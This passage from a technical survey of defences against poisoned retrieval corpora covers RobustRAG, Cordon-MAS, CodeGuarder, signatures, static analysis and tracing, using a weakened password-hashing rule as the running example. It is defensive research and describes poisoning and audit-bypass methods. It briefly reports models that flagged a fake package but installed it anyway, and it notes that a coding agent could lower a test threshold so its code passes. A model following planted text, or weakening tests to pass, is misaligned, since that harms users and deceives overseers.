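Checking pages instead of edits would reduce the workload. If the 10,000 edits affect 500 pages, the operator can compare each page once with its approved version. At the same 5% rate, that would produce about 25 false alarms instead of 500. The actual number of false alarms would probably be higher, because a page that has gone through 20 honest edits differs more from its approved version than a page that has gone through one.

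## Limiting what one document can do to the answer

An operator can also assume that some poisoned documents will escape detection, and limit how much any one of them can change the answer. Ordinary RAG has no such limit, because the model reads all the passages in one prompt, where a single planted text can affect how it treats the others. Two defences that take this approach, RobustRAG and Cordon-MAS, separate the passages in different ways.

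### A vote among ten passages

In RobustRAG, the model answers the question from each passage separately, and software then combines the answers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call this strategy isolate-then-aggregate. A poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer based on that passage.

For multiple-choice questions, the software counts votes. Suppose the question is which function a new application should use for passwords, and the system retrieves ten passages. The attacker gets one planted passage into the top ten, which pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage and leaves nine genuine ones.

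| | Argon2id | bcrypt | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine genuine passages | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| With a planted passage that supports bcrypt | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Argon2id still wins, because the planted passage has only one vote, whatever it contains. More generally, if the attacker controls k′ of the k retrieved passages, the result can't change when the winner leads the runner-up by more than k′ votes among the k − k′ genuine passages. Here the lead is 4 and k′ is 1. If the genuine votes had split 5 to 4, the planted passage could have forced a tie.

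Xiang and colleagues certify a question if this rule holds and the winning answer is correct. With Mistral-7B and at most one poisoned passage in ten, they certified 71% of the questions in a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA. On those questions, the answer stays correct wherever the planted passage ranks, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With three poisoned passages in ten, they still certified more than half of the questions. With five, the genuine passages can't outnumber the planted ones, so the guarantee no longer holds.

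The certificate doesn't limit how many planted passages the retriever fetches. In PoisonedRAG, planted texts made up most or all of the retrieved passages, far more than the bound covers. The calculation also requires clean passages and a known right answer, so operators can use it to evaluate the defence on a test set but not to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

### Combining written answers

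Written answers are harder to count, because "Use Argon2id" and "Argon2id is the usual choice" should count as the same vote. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare keywords. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages. Another version adds up the next-token probabilities the model calculates from each passage, so no passage can contribute more than 1 to any token's total.

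The table shows results for Mistral-7B with ten passages. The two open-ended sets use the keyword version.

| Question set | Correct with no attack | Certified, one passage added | Certified, one passage edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, open-ended | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| Natural Questions | 61% | 26% | 20% |

Editing is the stronger attack because the attacker chooses which passage to change. If they alter one that supported the right answer, that answer loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two.

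Real attacks did less damage than the certificate allows for. On open-ended RealtimeQA, a single PoisonedRAG passage had an attack success rate of 80% without a defence and 15% with keyword aggregation. The defended system still answered 72% of questions correctly, nearly twice the certified share. A better attack might close part of that gap. The rest may come from the certification procedure, which counts a question as a failure when there are too many borderline keywords to check.

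*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports that a single planted document still succeeded on 43% of targeted questions from Natural Questions, 39% from HotpotQA and 20% from MS-MARCO against a defence modelled on RobustRAG. These results don't contradict the certificate's guarantee, which covers only a minority of the questions in Natural Questions. Coverage is probably limited because, as Zhang and colleagues found, few retrieved passages support the right answer for many questions.

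Isolation also makes the model worse at answering questions that need facts from several documents, because it never processes two passages together. Choudhary and colleagues consider this a fundamental failure of the design. They also say that strict keyword filtering often discards genuine content along with the poison. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. Its ten separate runs didn't take ten times as long because each run processes only one passage.

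### Four agents and a risk score

RobustRAG still lets a model answer directly from a poisoned passage and relies on the other answers to outvote that answer. *Cordon-MAS*, from May 2026, keeps the retrieved text away from the model that writes the final answer. It divides the work among four language-model agents, each with access to different information.

The extractor is the only agent that reads the retrieved documents. It turns each relevant statement into a claim card that lists an entity, a relation, an object and the source document. For example, "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes (Coltsfoot, supports, sleep). The card leaves out the appeal to research, which an attacker might have added to persuade the model.

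The auditor receives the cards and gives each claim a risk score:

R = I(1 − S)

I is the claim's influence, measured by how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. S is its support, the share of other documents' claims about the same entity that agree with it. The auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65 and certifies it if R is 0.45 or less. It treats claims in between as uncertain and withholds them too.

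Suppose five documents each make a claim about how to store passwords, and two of the claims have the same influence:

| Claim | I | S | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 is adequate, which none of the other four supports | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | Rejected |
| Argon2id is the first choice, which three of the other four support | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.20 | Certified |

The gate then classifies the certified claims as sufficient to answer the question, insufficient, or in conflict. If they are sufficient, the synthesizer writes the answer from those claims alone. Otherwise, the system refuses to answer.

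### Detecting a contradiction without acting on it

This separation exists because a model may notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. *Cordon-MAS* calls this the monitoring-control gap. Some Sonnet runs in the Context Hub test did this too, warning about the fake package but adding it anyway.

The developers told DeepSeek-Chat to check its documents for contradictions, ignore suspicious claims and prefer "I don't know" when sources conflicted. On 100 questions from SciFact (scientific claims) and Natural Questions, this prompt reduced the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%.

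A second method separated detection from action. The model first classified the whole set of documents as safe or dangerous. If it chose "dangerous", a second call instructed it to ignore the documents and answer from memory. This lowered the ASR to 10% with the same model and questions, which supports the idea that a warning works better when it changes what the model does next than when it is just another input.

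The 24% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper says the model detected contradictions in its reasoning, but doesn't say how many of the successful attacks this happened in. In some of them, the model may simply have failed to notice the contradiction. The paper also reports that the prompted model said "I don't know" on 82% of poisoned questions. Its judge counts such replies as rejecting the false claim, so the model could have endorsed the claim on at most 18% of questions. The 24% and 82% figures are therefore inconsistent as described.

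### What the comparison measured

The main test used about 50 questions from each of five sets, with ten retrieved passages and planted texts in the style of Confundo. A judge model decided whether each answer endorsed the false claim. In the debate method, several models discuss the evidence before answering.

| Method | Mean ASR | Clean questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.5% | 100% |
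| TrustRAG | 26.0% | 73% |
| Debate | 16.8% | 100% |
| RobustRAG | 14.3% | 100% |
| Cordon-MAS | 2.1% | 60% |

Cordon-MAS endorsed the false claim on only 5 of 241 questions. TrustRAG, which removes groups of similar passages, hardly helped, and it refused to answer more clean questions than poisoned ones.

The comparison probably understates what RobustRAG can do. The paper describes the standard attack as planting one document per question, but in its test of different retrieval depths, about 47% of the retrieved passages were poisoned, which is close to the level at which RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds. The sample answers attributed to RobustRAG also refer to two groups of passages, so poisoning one group is enough to corrupt half the vote. Xiang and colleagues normally use ten groups of one passage each.

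The 2.1% is also an optimistic estimate. When the developers repeated the test with about 100 new SciFact questions, the same auditor reduced the ASR from 65% to 47%, compared with a reduction from 62% to 2% in the main test. An improved auditor lowered the ASR on the new questions to 27%. The developers attribute most of the difference between the tests to the choice of questions, because the new ones happened to retrieve more planted documents that agreed with one another. They consider the larger sample the more reliable estimate for SciFact but keep the earlier figures in the main comparison.

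### The cost of refusing

Cordon-MAS refused 40% of clean questions. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which describes another aggregation method, points out that a system can lower its ASR just by refusing everything, so it sets a minimum accuracy that any defence must reach. Cordon-MAS does reasonably well by that standard, answering about 49% of clean questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system.

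Those two percentages need careful interpretation because *Cordon-MAS* measured correctness on only three of the five question sets. On those three, its tables imply that about 56% of answers were correct with the defence and 60% without it. With either pair of figures, the defence lowers the share of correct answers by about four percentage points, and most of its refusals replace answers that would have been wrong or only partly right.

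Cordon-MAS was right on 82% of the questions it answered, and the developers conclude that certified claims make answers more reliable. However, it may have refused the harder questions. Comparing both systems on the questions Cordon-MAS answered would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The refusal rate was highest, at 60%, on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents. The extractor handles each document separately, so it misses conclusions that depend on two of them. Each query also took 2.2 times as long as in the undefended system and cost 2.8 times as much.

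### Why isolation alone is not enough

The developers also give a theoretical argument that prompting can't fully solve the problem. A transformer has to attend to a token to judge it, and attending to it mixes some of its content into later calculations. A synthesizer that never receives the poisoned text can't attend to it. They present the argument as informal and don't prove that no prompt could reduce the attention to zero. Even if they are right, a token can influence the calculations without changing the answer.

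The argument also covers only the original wording, since a false claim can still reach the synthesizer on a claim card. When the developers removed the auditor and kept the other three agents, the mean ASR was 41%, higher than the 27.5% for the undefended system in the main test, even though the synthesizer still saw no retrieved text. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the auditor's choice of claims.

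That choice depends on agreement between documents, which an attacker can fake. Suppose the system retrieves five genuine documents and five planted ones, and each group agrees on its own claim. Four of the other nine documents support each document's claim, so S is 0.44. With an influence of 0.8, R is about 0.44 for both the true claim and the false one, and the auditor certifies both.

Planted documents that corroborated one another passed the audit in 70.3% of cases, and 63.3% also got past the gate. The developers reported an attack success rate of only 8% to 10%, but they estimated it by scaling the bypass rates rather than by judging the answers.

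A CorruptRAG-style attack with five planted texts per question gave a similar result. On SciFact, the ASR was 62% without a defence and 60% with the original auditor. The improved auditor lowered it to 26% by also checking whether a claim fits what the model learned in training. This check should work less well for advice that changed after the model's training cutoff.

### Weakened advice in a vote or on a claim card

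Neither team tested weakened guidance, so how the two defences would handle it is an inference from their published designs.

Voting can help when several passages state the original rule. If an attacker deletes the warning about log files from one page and three other retrieved passages repeat it, RobustRAG can recover the warning from them. It can't do this when the altered document was the only source of the warning. The model then answers "I don't know" from each of the nine other passages, and RobustRAG leaves those replies out of the count.

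RobustRAG relaxes its keyword filter when few passages are relevant. For short answers, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least 20% of the answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. A keyword therefore has to appear in two of ten answers, but with five or fewer answers, one is enough, and every keyword in the altered passage's answer gets through. This rule prevents the system from discarding all its evidence, but it also removes the protection when a planted or edited passage has the least competition.

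Keyword aggregation also handles softened wording poorly, because the software keeps nouns, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers but drops verbs, including auxiliaries such as "must" and "should". "Must use Argon2id" and "may use Argon2id" therefore produce the same keyword. This removes the attacker's edit along with the genuine obligation, so the keywords don't indicate how firmly the model should state the rule.

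Shen and colleagues look for the largest group of documents that don't contradict each other, and this group would probably include the weakened passage too. They justify relying on contradictions by arguing that an attacker has to promote something the genuine documents would not, but an attacker who only weakens a rule doesn't have to do this.

Claim cards may lose the change for a different reason. If the extractor reduces "Every application except internal tools must hash passwords with Argon2id" to (passwords, hashed with, Argon2id), the card omits the added exception and matches one from an unaltered page, so the auditor would count the two as agreeing. As with keywords, dropping the qualifier also weakens the genuine rule, because the synthesizer can't restore a condition that no card contains.

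The loss isn't certain, because the extractor is prompted to copy statements word for word where possible, and a good one might keep the exception and the word "must". Even so, the auditor could miss a changed number, because it treats two objects as equivalent if they share more than half of their distinct words. "Argon2id with at least 19 MiB of memory" and the same phrase with 9 MiB share seven of their nine distinct words, or 78%. Each version would therefore count as support for the other. If all the other documents had the original figure, the altered claim would have an S of 1 and a risk of 0.

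If the altered rule is the only one of its kind, S is 0 and R equals I. The auditor then rejects the rule if its influence is above 0.65, and evidence from a single document is also insufficient under the gate's instructions. This could stop the attack, but it would block the genuine version of the rule in the same way.

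## Checking documents and code against a trusted reference

Voting and auditing compare retrieved passages with one another, so they can do little to verify a rule that only one document states. An operator can check a document, or the code written from it, against something outside the retrieved set, such as a publisher's key, an approved copy, an official standard or a test. The earliest of these checks happen before the document enters the index.

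### Signatures and pinned versions

A wiki that requires verified accounts can show who made each edit. A digital signature can also reveal changes made after the text leaves the wiki. The publisher's software hashes the document and signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text hasn't changed since. If an attacker changes 19 MiB to 9 MiB in a signed copy of the password rule, the check fails.

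A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is sound. An employee with the authority to publish, or an attacker who has stolen the key, can weaken a rule and sign the result. In Context Hub, where contributors could label their own pages as official, signatures would have exposed a false claim of authorship, but not a poisoned page that a maintainer had merged and signed in good faith.

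A signature covers a whole document, but the retriever returns passages. The operator therefore has to verify the document before splitting it, then store a hash of each passage to detect later changes to the index.

Pinning means fixing one version of a document by its hash, so that a refresh doesn't bring in edits nobody has examined. It keeps out a series of small edits until someone moves the pin. But if the page was already poisoned when the operator pinned it, the poisoned text stays. Pinned pages also go out of date.

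Only two of the defences surveyed by Xu and colleagues focus mainly on where documents come from. D-RAG distributes provenance records and access control across several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to link an answer to its evidence. This link shows which text the model received, but that text can still be wrong.

### Review before retrieval

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, propose that two people approve any new security guidance before an assistant can retrieve it. In their design, which they haven't tested, experts review generated code and the system stores their comments for later requests. A new comment starts with a trust weight of 0, which keeps it out of normal retrieval until the second reviewer approves it. After that, its retrieval score is

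S(q, d) = π(source) × t(d) × R(q, d)

Here R is the relevance of document d to question q, t is the trust weight, and π is higher for the experts' comments than for public sources such as vendor advisories. Unlike ordinary similarity search, this formula takes the source into account. RAGRank, which Tran and colleagues describe, similarly adds the source's authority to the retrieval score.

The trust weight also rises when guidance leads to code that experts accept without edits and that passes automated checks. This could reward a weakened rule, because a login page works normally even when Argon2id is set to use too little memory. If the success score starts at 0.5 and each use moves it a tenth of the remaining distance towards 1 or 0, the weakened rule would score 0.83 after ten accepted uses. When an expert's comment conflicts with a public advisory, the design lowers the advisory's score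 and flags the pair for review. A bad comment from an insider could therefore outrank correct public advice until someone resolves the conflict.

Having two people review every edit takes a lot of staff time. An operator could limit the second review to edits that add, change or delete a number, an obligation, an exception or a prohibition. To catch gradual weakening, the reviewer should see the approved version as well as the latest one.

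### Comparison with OWASP or NIST

When an outside authority also covers a rule, software can check the company's text against the official version. For Argon2id, it must check memory and iterations together, because OWASP accepts 7 MiB with five iterations but not with two. Lowering the memory from 19 MiB to 9 MiB while keeping two iterations would fail this check, even if the attacker did it in ten small steps or had permission to publish.

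The comparison can show that a rule is weaker than OWASP's, but not that anyone tampered with it. OWASP's password rule has no exception for internal tools, so the software would flag a company rule that has one, although the company might have added the exception deliberately. An official text can also show that a change is legitimate. For example, a company that stops requiring password changes every 90 days is following NIST's current guidance.

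The reference has to come from the authority's own site, because outdated copies circulate elsewhere. Someone also has to update the figures in the checking software whenever the official ones change.

### How CodeGuarder adds security advice

In *Give LLMs a Security Course*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) present CodeGuarder, a system that leaves the retrieved code examples in the prompt and, at retrieval time, adds outside security advice that matches the request.

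The advice comes from real vulnerabilities and their patches. For each vulnerability, a language model described what the code was meant to do, why it was vulnerable and how the patch fixed it, with code examples of the flaw and the fix. This produced 15,087 entries for C, C++, Java and Python.

When a developer asks for a function, a language model splits the request into sub-tasks. Copying a string, for instance, involves allocating memory and then copying the text, and each step can introduce different mistakes. CodeGuarder retrieves the two closest entries for each sub-task and adds up their weights, which reflect how often language models make that kind of mistake. It then puts the entries for the five sub-tasks with the highest totals in the prompt.

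Splitting the request before searching makes the generated code more secure. With DeepSeek-V3 and a poisoned collection, 70% of the code was secure with the full CodeGuarder system, compared with 64% when it searched with the undivided request.

An entry about null pointers has a weight of 0.40, but any weakness missing from the list, including weak password hashing, gets 0.01. Because the password rule has such a low weight, CodeGuarder could easily drop "hash the password" from a request with more than five sub-tasks.

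### CodeGuarder's results, and CodePoisonRAG against it

Lin and colleagues tested four models on requests from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark, and used the benchmark's automatic detector to decide which outputs were secure. The table shows averages over the models and the four languages.

| Collection of code examples | Secure without CodeGuarder | Secure with it | Gain in percentage points |
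|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61% | 73% | 12 |
| Five vulnerable examples added for each known request | 51% | 67% | 16 |
| Vulnerable examples added without knowing the requests | 60% | 73% | 13 |

The abstract reports larger improvements of 20%, 32% and 22% because they are relative to the starting values. The last row barely tests poisoning, since the added examples lowered the secure share by less than one percentage point. In the second row, CodeGuarder more than made up for the damage, but a third of the code was still insecure. The models also solved slightly more of the ordinary programming problems with the added advice.

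CodeGuarder's protection varied by type of weakness. With DeepSeek-V3, it prevented 89% of general memory-buffer errors but only 8% of path traversal flaws, which let a user reach files outside the intended folder.

Gadey and colleagues then tested CodePoisonRAG, their attack that uses one vulnerable function written for each task, against CodeGuarder. The table shows how many of the 85 attempts succeeded.

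| Model | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 79 (0.93) | 60 (0.71) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 68 (0.80) | 51 (0.60) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 (0.80) | 34 (0.40) |

CodeGuarder adds security advice to the prompt but isn't designed to remove poisoned examples, and 84 of the 85 still reached Code Llama's prompt. The model often followed the vulnerable example despite the advice against the vulnerability. With the defence, Code Llama still reproduced nine of ten cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run scripts in another user's browser, while Qwen reproduced one. The advice raised the average length from 1,238 to 2,236 tokens and the time per request from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

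The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. In its developers' own test with known requests, CodeGuarder reduced the share of insecure code by 28% for Code Llama and 27% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. With CodeGuarder, the number of successful CodePoisonRAG attacks fell by 24% and 25% for the same models. CodeGuarder seems to prevent about a quarter of the flaws in both tests, but CodePoisonRAG produces many more flaws to begin with.

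### Who guards the security knowledge

CodeGuarder also retrieves its security knowledge from a corpus by similarity search. Lin and colleagues poisoned only the collection of code examples, and the CodePoisonRAG attacker had no access to the defence, so neither study shows what would happen if someone changed the security knowledge. A weakened entry could do more harm than a vulnerable code example, because the prompt would present it as security guidance.

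This corpus should be easier to protect because its operator controls it, it changes less often than a wiki, and strangers have no reason to edit it. Signing and pinning therefore suit it well. But the original vulnerability reports and patches come from outside, and a language model wrote the entries. Reading all 15,087 entries at one minute each would take about 250 hours.

The advice can also be poor when no attacker has tampered with it. Lin and colleagues give the use of C's strncpy function to copy a string safely as an example of a useful guideline. But when the text fills the available space, strncpy omits the marker that ends the string, and a program that later reads the string can continue past its end into neighbouring memory.

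### How much static analysers miss

After the assistant has written the code, a static analyser can search it for known weaknesses without running it. The analyser doesn't process the retrieved documents, so persuasive wording in a poisoned page can't affect its results, but it only finds weaknesses that its rules cover.

Firouzi and Ghafari compared two widely used analysers with human judgement on 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. A reviewer checked each program for one particular weakness and found it in 39% of them. A second reviewer independently checked 108 of the programs and agreed almost completely with the first.

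| Analyser | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both raise the alarm | 30% | 76% |

CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep missed nearly half. These figures imply that an operator who acted on an alarm from either tool would catch 58% of the vulnerable programs, but half of the alarms would be false. The reviewers looked only for the weakness each task was designed to provoke, so some alarms about other weaknesses may have been correct.

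Analysers also give conflicting results. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) ran three of them, CodeQL, Snyk Code and CodeShield, on C and C++ code from ten models. CodeQL reported 37 kinds of weakness and Snyk Code reported 10. When the models were told to write secure code, CodeQL's count fell to 29 while Snyk Code's rose to 12, so the two counts conflict on whether the instructions helped. In one program that *PurpCode* (2025) examines, CodeQL reported a harmless problem with a variable but missed a flaw that could exhaust the computer's resources. Amazon's CodeGuru found that flaw.

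Such gaps arise partly because many analysers trace untrusted input through a program using fixed lists of where it enters and where it can do harm. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) cites research in which these lists caused both false alarms and misses because they don't account for what the particular application does.

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tried to exploit code that analysers had passed. Of 1,355 Python programs, 654 passed both Semgrep and Bandit, another analyser. A language model flagged 235 of these as suspicious and tried to attack them in isolated containers. It confirmed a weakness in 83, or 12.7% of the 654.

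The true share could be higher, because the model attacked only the programs it had flagged as suspect. It is probably lower for ordinary code, because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. The same small model also both proposed the weaknesses and judged whether the attacks had worked.

Pourleyli and colleagues' results for CWE-916, password hashing that takes too little computation, come closest to the password rule. Neither analyser reported this weakness anywhere in the collection. The model flagged it as possible in 14 programs that had passed both analysers and confirmed it in nine. Static analysis of the whole collection took 77 seconds, while the two model-based stages took nearly 29 hours and 96 million tokens. The researchers therefore recommend running attack tests only on selected code.

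### A test for the password rule

A company that knows what it requires can write a test that takes much less work. Libraries usually store an Argon2 hash as a line of text that also records the variant, memory, number of iterations and parallelism. The test creates a dummy account, reads the stored line and compares these settings with the company's minimum. It would catch Argon2d, 9 MiB with two iterations or an MD5 hash, regardless of which document led the assistant to write the code. A second test can log in with a made-up password and search the log files for it, but it covers only the parts of the program that it runs.

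These tests need a trusted reference too, because the minimum is now a number in a test file, and a coding agent that can edit the file might lower the number to make its code pass. The company should keep such tests where the agent can't change them. It should also run them on internal tools, since an attacker could otherwise exempt those tools from the test by adding an exception to the rule.

### Checking the packages

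Generated code may also import a malicious package, as in ImportSnare and the Context Hub test. The simplest check is whether a package with that name exists. This check would have caught the fake package in all 115 runs where Claude Code wrote it into the project, but it wouldn't catch a package that an attacker had already published.

The operator also has to confirm that the package is the intended one. For a payment service, the operator can check the package name against the service's own website rather than the retrieved guide. A company can keep a list of approved packages, pin each one by its hash and require a person to approve additions. This delays developers who need a new package, and it relies on the approver looking beyond the documentation that recommended it. As with a document, a matching hash shows that the package hasn't changed since it was approved, but it may have been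 unsafe then.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

When someone reports a bad answer, the operator has to find the document that caused it. Deleting the passages that were in the prompt may not be enough, because other planted texts can move up to replace them. RAGForensics, the system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), therefore retrieves the top passages for the reported question, identifies and sets aside those responsible for the wrong answer, and retrieves again until no poisoned text remains among the top results.

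Suppose the system retrieves five passages at a time and an attacker has planted eight for this question. The first round finds five planted passages, and the second finds the other three along with two genuine ones. The third finds only genuine passages, so the search ends without examining the rest of the corpus. A planted passage that ranked below these would go undetected, however, and might still be retrieved for a differently worded question.

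Tran and colleagues describe several related methods. RAGOrigin combines a document's retrieval rank, its relevance and its effect on the answer. ContextCite traces a statement to the parts of the prompt that support it. TracLLM improves such estimates for long prompts, and AttnTrace uses the model's attention to reduce the computation they require. Tran and colleagues consider tracing still largely diagnostic rather than preventive.

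All of these methods start from an answer that someone has recognised as bad. A developer who reads "Consider Argon2id" is unlikely to report it. If someone discovers the problem months later, the page may have changed again, so the operator needs a log of the exact passages behind each answer. The page's edit history can then show who weakened the rule and when. To find code already written from the weakened rule, the operator also needs a record linking each software change to the passages the assistant received.

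### The password rule at every stage

| Check | What it could catch | What could get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and pinning | An outsider's change to a published copy | A change by an authorised employee | Managing keys and renewing old pages |
| Review against the approved version | Softer wording, an exception, a lower number or a deleted warning | A change that the reviewers miss or approve | Reviewers' time |
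| Comparison with OWASP | Too little memory for the number of iterations, or an added exception | A change to a point OWASP doesn't cover | Updating the figures and explaining deliberate differences |
| CodeGuarder | Perhaps an obsolete hash | Probably a low memory setting | About 4 seconds and 1,000 tokens per request |
| General static analysis | An obsolete hash such as MD5 | Probably Argon2id with too little memory | Seconds, plus time spent on false alarms |
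| The company's own tests | The wrong variant, too little memory or a password in the logs | Code in projects that don't run the tests | Writing the tests and protecting them |
| Tracing | The source of a reported answer | A weak answer that nobody reports | Keeping detailed logs |

The entries for the password rule are inferences from how each check works. None of these studies followed a weakened document through all the stages.

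Many of a company's rules can't be checked against an outside reference. Suppose an internal page states, "Support staff must get a second approval before resetting an administrator's password", and someone changes "must" to "should". OWASP's password-storage advice doesn't cover reset approvals, CodeGuarder's entries come from other people's software, and a general static analyser has no rule about who approves a reset. A test can enforce the second approval if the reset goes through the company's own software, but only if someone wrote the test from the original rule.

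The signature, the pin and the review all depend on the company having approved a sound version at some point. If the page was already weakened when the company first stored a copy, every later comparison would confirm the weaker rule. The reviewer would have to ask the person who set the rule, or find a record of the decision that the page's editors can't change.
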